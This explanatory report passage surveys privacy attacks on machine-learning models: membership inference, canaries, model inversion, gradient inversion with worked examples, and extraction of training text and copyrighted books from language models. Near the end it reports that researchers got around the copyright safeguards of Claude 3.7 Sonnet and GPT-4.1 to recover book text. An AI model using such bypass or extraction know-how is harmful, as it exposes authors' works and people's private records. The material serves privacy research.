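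In each experiment, the researchers trained each model on a random half of a pool of passages, so members and non-members did not differ systematically in date or style. Most experiments used 128 reference models. Increasing the number from 256 to 512 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

The researchers first trained models in a realistic way, with one epoch and 20 tokens per parameter:

| Parameters | AUC |
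|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA beat guessing at every size, so one pass over the data leaves a detectable trace. But its score never reached 0.7, even with resources few attackers have. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what tests that use fewer resources could achieve in the same setting.

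The scores don't rise or fall steadily with size, but the dips don't mean much, because training settings may also affect the score. Another 140-million-parameter model, trained with a very different learning rate, had an AUC of only 0.573 after one epoch. When the researchers instead trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million passages, larger models consistently leaked more. In realistic training, a larger model also gets more data, which reduces leakage and so counteracts the effect of size.

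Repeating data had a clearer effect. The membership test had an AUC of 0.620 on a 44-million-parameter model trained once on its full dataset. When the researchers halved the dataset and trained on it twice, keeping the total number of tokens the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. Training the second 140-million-parameter model for ten epochs raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. A company that repeats its best data several times during pretraining may therefore make that data easier to detect than the rest.

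A membership test can score well on average and still be unreliable on individual passages. To test this, Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same 500,000 passages, changing only their random order, and ran LiRA against each copy. The AUC was stable at about 0.752. But at a 2% false positive rate, LiRA's verdicts on 18.4% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, because it flagged each of them in roughly half of the copies. If the definition of instability is loosened to include members flagged in about 27% to 73% of the copies, the share rises to 39.8%.

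Stricter thresholds didn't solve the problem. At a 0.1% false positive rate, about 15% of the correct flags were still as random as a coin flip, because a different shuffle of the same data could easily have reversed them. The training set was about a thirtieth of the realistic size for the model, which made the test more successful overall than it would normally be.

Part of the instability probably comes from the order of the training data. Passages used late in training tended to be easier to detect than those used early, and a new shuffle changes which passages come late. Long passages were also easier to detect. In the realistic 140-million-parameter experiment, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring passages were members. Guessing would have given about 500, since half the pool was in the training data.

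These models are all far smaller than commercial ones, so the AUC for a frontier model is unknown. Testers with inside access might also do better than LiRA. SAFR AI's *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs* reports very strong test results on pretrained models when testers could compute the model's gradients and already had a random sample of less than 0.001% of its training data. Outsiders trying to find out what a company trained on have neither the gradients nor such a sample.

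Other researchers have looked for better signs of membership in the model's ordinary output. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) measures how perplexity changes from one part of a passage to the next, because a single average loss discards the order of the words. The paper reports that this method significantly outperforms earlier tests on pretrained models. Hayes and colleagues' results suggest that such refinements can help only to a limited extent when the target model has seen each passage only once.

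### Fine-tuned models are easier targets

Fine-tuning removes most of the obstacles to membership tests. The dataset is small, and developers often train on it several times. The base model also makes an excellent reference, because it is nearly the same model without the fine-tuning. If the base model has open weights, the tester can download it instead of training a reference model.

Recent tests focus on tokens that the model predicts poorly. For example, a base model might give an unusual surname in a medical note a probability of 1%, while the fine-tuned model gives it 8%, though both still give another word a higher probability. Learning the general style of medical notes would make common phrases more likely but would hardly affect this surname, so the increase suggests that the fine-tuned model was trained on this particular note.

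Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, used the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. Their score measures whether the probabilities of the correct tokens at those positions are mostly higher or lower than in the base model. On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the test found 66.3% of members at a 1% false positive rate, while the best earlier method found 17.5%. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the figures were 14.0% and 1.8%. The AUC was 0.98, so a test can rank members above non-members almost perfectly and still miss 86% of members at a very low false positive rate.

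The advantage of hard tokens depends on the text. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (Jawad, Xiao and Wu, 2026) compared a similar test with seven others on four datasets. The test had the best overall scores on three, including clinical notes, but fell slightly behind on film reviews, which are short and formulaic. At low false positive rates, it led on all four.

Tests without a reference model remain weak even after fine-tuning. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these tests found only about 1–3% of members at a 1% false positive rate, where guessing would find 1%. The gap between these results and the 66.3% comes partly from different models and datasets, so it doesn't show exactly how much a reference model helps. Still, a company that fine-tunes a public model on customer records has more reason to worry about membership inference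 than one whose customers' public web posts were in a pretraining corpus.

### What would count as proof

An author who suspects that a company trained a model on their book wants evidence that would convince a judge. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that an ordinary membership test can't provide it, however good the test becomes. The author has to show that the test has a low false positive rate, meaning that it would rarely have flagged the book if the company had left it out. To measure that rate, someone would have to retrain the model many times on the same data without the book. Outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the training method, and couldn't afford the computation if they did.

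The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts that the model can't have seen and count how many it flags. Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how this can go wrong. Models trained without the book have a low loss on it half the time, because of chance events in training, but always have a high loss on other unseen texts. A test that flags low losses would flag none of those other texts, so its false positive rate would appear to be zero, when the true rate for the book is 50%.

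Real comparison texts also tend to differ from the disputed text, as the WikiMIA pages did. An accuser could reduce the difference by choosing texts from just before and just after the model's stated cutoff date. But this only works for material published near the cutoff, and the company may have copied the website months or years earlier. The stated cutoff date can also be wrong.

A defendant could also show that the test flags the wrong texts. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flagged non-members that closely resembled a real member, and imagined an accused company using this to discredit an auditor in court. A newer problem is AI-generated text, which tends to have a low loss because language models write by choosing tokens to which they assign high probability. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Membership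 Inference for Large Language Models under Adversarial Generative Corruption*, found that existing tests can rate such text as more likely to be training data than the actual training data, even when a different model wrote it. Their own method, which combines several membership tests with detectors of AI-generated text, largely withstood this problem, but it still doesn't show how a model trained without the disputed text would behave.

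### Testing a whole dataset

A membership test that is barely better than chance on one passage may be convincing over thousands. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) builds on this idea. In its main scenario, a neutral arbiter obtains the model's probabilities and compares how the model behaves on an author's published work with how it behaves on similar work the author never released.

Combining passages can improve a test greatly. Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.55 and its scores for members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width. Members then score about 0.18 standard deviations higher on average. With 1,000 independent passages of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/1,000), or about 0.045 standard deviations. The expected gap is about four times that, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 trials.

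Pooling magnifies bias in the same way. If the unpublished passages are slightly rougher than the published ones, and this alone shifts the scores by 0.18 standard deviations, the test will falsely indicate that a model was trained on the published passages. Using earlier drafts, an obvious choice for comparison, risks this bias because authors revise drafts to change them.

Zhang and colleagues raise another objection, which applies even if the published and unpublished versions are equally polished. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the published version, because it learned the name from reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia articles written after publication. The same reasoning weakens the claim that a chatbot must have been trained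 on a book because it can summarise it.

Dataset inference is more credible for material that few people have discussed and that has a truly random held-out portion. It also requires a good deal of cooperation from the developer, since commercial services often don't show the probabilities it uses. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) offers a version that needs only the model's answers, but it fails if the developer trained on less than half of the dataset.

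### Planting a random string

Publishers can avoid the problem of comparison texts by preparing for a test before they publish. They generate a list of random strings, pick one at random as the canary, and put it in the article, perhaps where only a crawler will read it. Later, they calculate the model's loss on every string on the list and see where the canary ranks.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely strings and the canary has the lowest loss. If the model had never trained on it, the choice of string would have had no effect on the model. Exactly one string on the list has the lowest loss (leaving ties aside), and the publisher's random draw had a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it. In general, if a publisher counts any rank from 1 to *k* as a positive result, then

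false positive rate ≤ *k* / (number of strings on the list)

Counting a place in the top ten out of 1,000 as a positive result therefore gives a false positive rate of at most 1%. This calculation relies only on the publisher's random draw, so it doesn't require retraining the model or knowing anything about its other data. It also holds if the model behaves strangely on one string, since the publisher was unlikely to draw that string.

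The chance that the canary would rank first if the model had not trained on it is 1 in 1,000. The probability that the company is innocent is a different number, because it also depends on the other evidence. The 1 in 1,000 figure applies only to a test planned in advance. A publisher who tried 100 separate canaries against a model that had trained on none of them would have a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one rank first. But two independent canaries would both rank first by chance only once in a million pairs.

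The publisher must be able to prove that the draw was random and that the list existed beforehand, for instance by lodging records of both with a third party. The string must also be meaningless, because people might quote a memorable phrase elsewhere, as they do with Harry Potter, and a model could learn it from those quotations.

The guarantee limits false accusations but not missed cases. A model may train on a canary once and retain too little for it to stand out among 1,000 strings. Repeating the string on many pages makes it easier to learn but also easier for deduplication to remove, and the filters that rejected most planted comments in the HALFLIFE study could reject canaries too. A low rank therefore doesn't show that the developer left the marked text out of training. The method also can't test for books and articles that are already online without a canary.

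A watermark hides the same kind of secret in the choice of words. The publisher uses a random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists and has a language model write or rephrase the text with a slight preference for words on one list. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the preference, and the publisher can test for it with the key. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected such training with high confidence when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. One publisher's text could realistically make up 5% of a fine-tuning dataset, but few publishers supply that much of a pretraining corpus.

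### Getting the text back

The accuser has a simpler kind of evidence if the model reproduces a long passage word for word. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another ranking test, in which the disputed text comes first among all the plausible ways to continue a prompt. If the continuations are about equally likely in advance, then

false positive rate ≲ (number of prompts tried) / (number of plausible continuations)

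Suppose a passage has 50 tokens and a writer could plausibly have chosen among ten tokens at each point. There are 10⁵⁰ possible continuations, so a million prompts would produce a match by chance with a probability of only about 10⁻⁴⁴. If the passage is so predictable that the writer had a real choice at only ten points, between two tokens each time, there are only 1,024 continuations. A hundred prompts would then produce a match by chance about one time in ten.

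For this reason, the output has to be long and hard to predict, and the prompt must not contain it. A model can continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", or repeat a string on request, without having trained on that text. Real continuations are never equally likely, so the formula is only a rough guide, but several sentences of distinctive prose are extremely unlikely to match by chance. Such a match proves that the model trained on the words, but they may have come from a pirated copy or a long quotation on another site rather than from the author's own page.

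Failure to extract a passage is weak evidence that the model did not train on it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 passages that LiRA rated most likely to be members, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Of the 1,000 passages, 713 had been in the training data, but the highest probability was about 0.7% and most were effectively zero.

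## How are private records reconstructed from a model or its training updates?

Membership inference requires a complete record to test. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker starts with part of a record, or with only a label such as a person's name, and tries to recover the rest. Model inversion does this with a model's outputs or parameters, while gradient inversion uses the updates that participants exchange during training. (A generative model may also simply output text or images it has memorised.)

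### A genetic marker from a drug dose

In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues introduced model inversion by attacking a formula that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. The formula takes a patient's genetic markers, age, weight and other details and returns a dose. The attacker already knows the dose and some of the other details, and tries to infer one of the patient's genetic markers.

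VKORC1 has only three possible combinations of variants, so the attacker can try them all. For each one, the attacker completes the record, calculates the dose and multiplies two numbers: how well the calculated dose fits the real one, and how common the combination is. Suppose the real dose is 22 and the formula's typical error is 5. With invented figures for the rest, the scores are:

| Combination | Calculated dose | Fit | Share of population | Score |
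|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 40 | 0.002 | 35% | 0.001 |
| A/G | 30 | 0.278 | 40% | 0.111 |
| A/A | 20 | 0.923 | 25% | 0.231 |

A/A is the best guess even though it is the rarest, with a probability of about 67%.

Fredrikson and colleagues built their formula from the records of 2,644 patients. The attack identified the VKORC1 combination correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common one. A model trained on the original records to predict the marker was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack. But for CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than guessing the most common combination, because the dose gives too little information about that gene in a formula of this kind.

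### Faces from a recognition model

Trying every possibility is hopeless for a picture with thousands of pixels. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, replaced it with a gradual search. The attacker starts with a blank image and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that makes the model more confident that the image shows a certain person. In its general form, the attack looks for the input *x* that minimises

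−log *p*(*y* | *x*) + λ*R*(*x*)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the model's confidence that *x* belongs to class *y*, *R*(*x*) is high for implausible inputs, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The warfarin attack has the same form, but its first term measures the fit and its second measures how rare the combination is.

The researchers tested the search on models trained to recognise 40 people from seven photographs each. With the simplest model, people who saw the reconstructed face picked the right person out of a line-up more than 80% of the time on average. They did worse with two more complex models, though still much better than guessing.

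Large networks resisted this search because they are highly confident about many images that look like noise to a person. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, solved the problem by using a generative model to supply the plausibility term. They trained a generator *G*, which turns a list of random numbers *z* into a picture, on public photographs of people who were not in the private data. They then searched for the best *z* instead of the best pixels, minimising

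−*D*(*G*(*z*)) − 100 log *C*(*G*(*z*))

where *D* scores how realistic the picture looks and *C* is the target model's confidence that it shows the chosen person. Almost every candidate is now some kind of face, so the search only has to find the right one. Zhang and colleagues report that this improved identification accuracy by about 75% over the earlier attack. *Plug & Play Attacks* (2022) made the method cheaper by using a single generator against many target models, but the attacker still needed full access to each model.

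The generator would produce a convincing face even without information from the target model, so a realistic picture is not evidence of a leak.

### A class average or an actual record?

Model inversion searches for the input that best fits a label, which may not be a training record. For example, if a classifier stores only the mean of each class and the training values for class A were 0, 1 and 5, inverting it gives 2, which is not one of them. Similarly, the warfarin attack could succeed just because people who need low doses tend to have a certain marker, whether or not they were in the study.

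Testing an attack on people whose data the developer never had shows how much of its accuracy depends on leaked training data. Fredrikson and colleagues ran their attack on 853 other warfarin patients, and it inferred VKORC1 genotype only three percentage points less accurately than it had for patients in the training data. So about 19 of the 22 points it gained over guessing came from a biological link that holds for patients in general, and the other three came from a leak about the patients in the training data. The difference was small, but it persisted when the researchers divided the patients differently.

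The 2015 paper found a much larger difference with decision trees, models that sort records by a series of questions. One tree was trained on a survey of 553 people about how they liked their steak, which also asked whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The published tree included the number of training records on each branch. Suppose that what an attacker knows about someone fits two branches, one with nine records of people who had cheated and one with a single record of someone who hadn't. If that person took the survey, they have probably cheated. The researchers tested the attack on the 332 people who had answered the questions about steak and cheating. It identified 21% of those who had admitted cheating, with no false accusations. It was far less precise for people whose answers the researchers had left out of the training data.

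Another way is to check whether the attacker needs the model. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) compared attacks with imputation, the standard statistical method for filling in a missing value from similar records. In one test, the attacker had to pick the 100 hospital patients most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows how many of the 100 patients picked were Hispanic.

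| Similar records the attacker already has | Imputation, without the model | Attack using the model's outputs | Attack using the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

The model gave almost no advantage to an attacker who already had plenty of similar records, but an attacker with only 50 doubled their success by reading the model's weights. Jayaraman and Evans attribute even that gain to what the model revealed about the population, so the attack also works on people whose records were not in the training data. It can harm people even if they refuse to contribute their records.

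Whether a class average is private depends on the class. A typical picture of one person shows what that person looks like, but a typical scan of a well-known disease shows only what textbooks already show. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*. They find that many individual training images had no counterpart among the reconstructions, even with the most advanced attack.

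Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared ten reconstruction attacks and found that none recovered a training set exactly. They also measured coverage, the share of training images that were the closest match to at least one reconstruction. For the attack from *The Secret Revealer*, coverage fell from 61% with 2,000 training faces to 32% with 20,000. Even these figures overstate the leak, since the closest match may be a poor one. They conclude that current attacks tend to recover general information about the data rather than the details of individual images.

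Researchers also disagree about how often reconstructed faces show the right person. They usually check with a second classifier trained on the same private photographs. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, instead asked Google's Gemini 2.0 whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs. For one widely used attack, the success rate fell from 91% to 28%, and none of the 27 combinations of attack and model they re-scored reached 80%. The second classifier had accepted about 90% of the reconstructions that Gemini rejected, but fewer than 1% of randomly chosen real faces. The search had evidently found patterns that the attacked model and the second classifier both responded to but that have little to do with a person's appearance.

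Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, argue that standard tests instead understate how well these attacks work. They changed the attack's loss function and made its search steps ten times larger. On one set of celebrity faces, success rates rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. Against one defence that had looked strong, the rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. Results also depended on the classifier used to evaluate the reconstructions. For another model, the usual classifier recognised 43% of the reconstructions, while one trained to rely more on visible features recognised 90% of the same pictures.

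The two papers are compatible, because an attack can be weaker than it should be and its success can still be overstated. But Smith and colleagues also used classifiers as judges, so part of the increase they found may not be visible to a person. A picture that passes both tests does not necessarily resemble any particular training photograph.

### Facts about the whole dataset

Some attackers don't want individual records. Property inference recovers a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of a company's customers who are in debt. Suppose a hospital publishes an average blood reading of 7, and an attacker knows that smokers average 10 and non-smokers 6. If *s* is the share of smokers, then

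10*s* + 6(1 − *s*) = 7

so *s* is 0.25. The attacker now knows that a quarter of the patients smoke, but not which ones.

To find out whether a neural network's training data has a certain property, an attacker can train one group of shadow models on datasets that have the property and another group on datasets that don't. The attacker then trains a further model to tell the two groups apart and applies it to the target network. An inaccurate reconstruction can also reveal properties of the training data. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) gives the example of an attack that produces pictures of cats and dogs, none of which match a training picture, but which still show the attacker what sort of data the model was trained on.

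### Records from training updates

Gradient inversion largely avoids the problem of class averages, because each update in federated learning comes from particular records. A single division can recover a record from the update to a linear layer with a bias, a common part of neural networks.

Suppose one neuron in the layer calculates *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights and *b* is the bias. Let *e* be the output error, the rate at which the loss changes as the neuron's output changes. Raising *w*₁ by a tiny amount raises the output by *x*₁ times that amount, so the gradient for *w*₁ is *ex*₁. Likewise, the gradient for *w*₂ is *ex*₂ and the gradient for *b* is *e*. If the private input is (3, 5) and the error is 2, the participant sends gradients of 6 and 10 for the weights and 2 for the bias. The server divides 6 and 10 by 2 and gets (3, 5). The server doesn't need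 to know the correct label or the loss, and the method fails only if the error is zero.

Image networks usually begin with layers that apply the same weights to many parts of the picture, so this division doesn't return the pixels. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, used a search instead. The attacker makes up a random input *x*′ and label *y*′, calculates their gradient and adjusts both to minimise

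‖∇*L*(*x*′, *y*′) − *g*‖²

where *g* is the gradient the participant sent. As the two gradients converge, the invented input tends to approach the real one. Zhu and colleagues recovered images accurate to the pixel and text that matched token for token. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, compared only the directions of the gradients and ignored their size, much as the *Witches' Brew* poisoning attack does. They recovered high-resolution images from trained deep networks, and argued that averaging over several images or several training steps does not protect users.

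Averaging makes the problem harder. Suppose the participant adds a second record, (1, 9), which also has an error of 2. The combined gradients are 8 and 28 for the weights and 4 for the bias, and the division gives (2, 7). That is the midpoint of the two records, but also of (0, 4) and (4, 10). A real layer has many neurons that mix the records in different proportions, which gives the attacker more equations, but larger batches add more unknowns.

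Participants also often take several training steps and then send only the total change. In the averaging example, where each step is a quarter of the gradient, a participant whose record is 10 moves the model from 5 to 7.5 and then to 8.75. A participant whose record is 12.5 moves it from 5 to 8.75 in one step, so both send the same change. The server's operator usually knows the number of steps, but not which records were used in each one.

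Researchers dispute how practical this threat still is. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) examined attacks in which the server follows the rules but searches for images that match the updates it receives. They conclude that recovering images this way "appears improbable" in modern systems tuned for performance, even from an update based on a single image. Their finding covers image classification and object detection, not text.

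Other attacks use algebra instead of a search. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero when the weighted sum of its inputs is negative, and a record that causes this contributes nothing to the neuron's gradient. Each neuron's gradient therefore combines contributions from only some of the records. The SPEAR attack used this structure to separate the records, but its running time grew exponentially with batch size. *SPEAR++* (2025) handles batches ten times as large and still works when participants add some noise or take several local training steps. It applies only to linear layers whose neurons behave this way. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes further extensions to large batches, leakage that builds up over several rounds, and language models.

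### When the server is dishonest

A server that breaks the rules can undo much of the protection that batches provide, because it chooses the model that participants train. With the earlier batch of (3, 5) and (1, 9), the server could send out a neuron with both weights set to 1 and a bias of −9. The first record gives 3 + 5 − 9 = −1, so the neuron outputs zero and the record contributes nothing to its gradient. The second gives 1 + 9 − 9 = 1, so the neuron outputs 1 and only this record affects the gradient. If the neuron's error is 2, the gradients are 2 and 18 for the weights and 2 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient recovers (1, 9) exactly.

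The server doesn't know the records in advance, so it can't choose a bias that is sure to isolate one. But it can send many neurons with different weights and biases, so that some are likely to respond to only one record. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) cites several attacks by dishonest servers, including *Robbing the Fed*, which modifies the model, and *Fishing for User Data*, which magnifies gradients in large batches.

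The reassuring results of Valadi and colleagues therefore don't apply to a participant who distrusts the server's operator. A participant could inspect the model for strange weights, but a phone user is unlikely to do so. (Secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of many updates, and added noise both make the attack harder.)

### Records from the finished weights

Someone who has only the finished model can't see the individual updates, but the weights are the sum of all of them. In 2022, Haim and colleagues showed that this can be enough under certain conditions. As Wen and colleagues explain, for some simple networks with two classes and an idealised form of training, the final weights θ are a combination of the model's gradients at the training records:

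θ = Σ *cᵢ* ∇*f*(*xᵢ*)

Here *f* is the network's output, the gradient is with respect to the weights, and each *cᵢ* is an unknown number. The attacker searches for records *xᵢ* and values of *cᵢ* that reproduce the weights. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) points out that the attacker in this setting has no training records to start from and doesn't know how many there were.

The method needs enough weights to determine all the records. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) reconstructed training pictures from a small network trained on 100 colour images. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the attacker had 307,200 unknowns to recover, and the last layer alone had four times as many weights. The attacker also had to know that layer's starting weights. Results are much worse under less favourable conditions. When Wen and colleagues tried Haim and colleagues'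 attack on a larger network trained on 1,000 faces, the reconstructions scored 0.039 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical.

Large language models are at the opposite extreme. They are usually trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so nobody should expect to recover the whole training set from the weights, although a model may have memorised individual passages. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) aims only to approximate the training data.

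Fine-tuning gives the attacker a better starting point when the base model is public, because subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights leaves only the changes that the new data caused. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) works from this difference, though its guarantees depend on assumptions about the data and the loss. A service that regularly retrains its model can expose new records in a similar way. For example, if three numbers average 6 and adding a fourth raises the average to 7, the fourth number is 4 × 7 − 3 × 6 = 10. Wen and colleagues describe Updates-Leak, which applies this idea to neural networks by comparing a model's outputs before and after an update. The attacker needs only queries and data similar to the training data.

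The most informed attacker knows every training record except one. This attacker can train many models, each on the known records plus a different candidate, and learn how the weights depend on the missing record. Balle and colleagues used this setting in 2022 to test the guarantees of differential privacy. Wen and colleagues describe the results as promising but leave the attack out of their own comparison because its assumptions differ so much from the usual ones.

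## How much training text can be recovered from a language model?

An attacker who has only gradients or weights must search for records that fit them. But a language model produces text, so an attacker can try to make it write out its training data directly. This attack, called training-data extraction, works only on text the model has memorised. Published estimates of how much a model has memorised vary widely, partly because researchers define memorisation differently.

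### What counts as memorised

The standard test measures "discoverable" memorisation. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data, then generates the next 50 by taking the most probable token at every step. The passage counts as memorised if those 50 tokens match the original exactly.

In everyday use, language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so one prompt can produce many different continuations. A probabilistic definition allows for this. The tester multiplies the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens,

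*p* = Pr(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × Pr(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × Pr(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

and counts the passage as memorised if *p* is above a chosen threshold.

A passage can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 90%. Choosing the most probable token reproduces the passage every time, but random sampling does so only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of the time, which is below a threshold of 1%. If the model instead gives 49 of the correct tokens a probability of 100% and the remaining one 45%, with 55% on a different token, choosing the most probable token never reproduces the passage, but random sampling does so 45% of the time.

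A low probability still matters if the attacker can try repeatedly. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of recovering a passage, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of recovering it at least once, and 300 attempts have a 95% chance. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 attempts to reach 95%.

Both definitions require the tester to have the beginning of the passage already. An author checking for their own book has it, but a thief looking for unknown phone numbers does not. A stricter definition therefore counts only text that the model produces without any of the original in the prompt. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so these experiments find only the minimum amount of text that can be recovered. Researchers also need the training data, or a large collection of similar text, to recognise training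 text in the output.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers generated hundreds of thousands of samples, selected 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 were in the training data. Some contained real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

A follow-up study by many of the same researchers found that memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data and the length of the prompt. One model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of prompt and 65% when given 450. The sample contained unusually many repeated passages, so these percentages don't apply to the training data as a whole.

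Post-training teaches chatbots to reply to a text instead of continuing it, so a chatbot that doesn't complete a passage on request may still have memorised it. This made chatbots seem safer than they were. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text, the longest just over 4,000 characters. They didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a large collection of web text.

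### Books in open-weight models

Most of these studies reported averages over random passages, from which an author can learn little about one particular book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on each of 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers have used for training. The researchers chose half of the 200 at random, and the other half included popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

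They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. For each passage, they calculated the probability that the model would complete the second half from the first. They then measured coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one completion above a given probability. The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers suing Meta.

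| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

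All three models had trained on both books. Meta's two Llama models are similar in size, but the newer one had memorised far more of Harry Potter. It had also memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, yet its average over random Books3 passages was only about 0.6%. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% in both Llama models, even at the researchers' lowest threshold of 0.1%.

A completion could be a lucky guess, so the researchers ran the same procedure on text the models could not have memorised. They tested Llama 3.1 on a novel published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting the model's training data. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could complete only famous quotations in one work of non-fiction, such as lines from the King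 James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. It had probably learned these elsewhere. The 0.1% threshold is therefore very cautious and probably understates how much the models memorised.

Longer prompts revealed more text, but coverage levelled off with prompts of up to 800 tokens, and some passages from books in the training data could not be recovered.

Each test supplies 50 tokens of the original, so high coverage doesn't mean that someone without the book could get it from the model. Random sampling would also soon produce errors, because even if the model had a 50% chance of reproducing each 50-token passage, it would get ten in a row right only about once in 1,000 tries. Cooper and colleagues therefore used a method without randomness, and Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly perfect copy of the first Harry Potter book from the first few words of chapter one.

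Hayes and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no chance of extracting even the most detectable passages from a model trained for a single pass over its data. Repetition is a likely reason for the difference. Cooper and colleagues expected popular books to be memorised more because other sources repeat parts of their text, so a model may see the same sentences many times even if the developer includes the book only once.

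### Books in commercial chatbots

Companies that sell access to a model add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text, and customers can't see the probabilities that Cooper and colleagues used. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. They tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them in copyright in the United States. The only text from each book that they gave the models was a short opening passage.

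They scored the output by the share of the book it reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. A passage had to match at least 100 words and appear in the right order. Earlier studies required only 50 tokens, or about 38 words, so these scores may leave out some memorised text. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the run |
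|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. The costs don't include that work. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which limited how much text was recovered, but it may still have memorised the rest.

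Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models. Each figure comes from a single run, usually the most successful one, and the settings differed between models. For Gemini, changing two settings greatly affected how much of the book was recovered.

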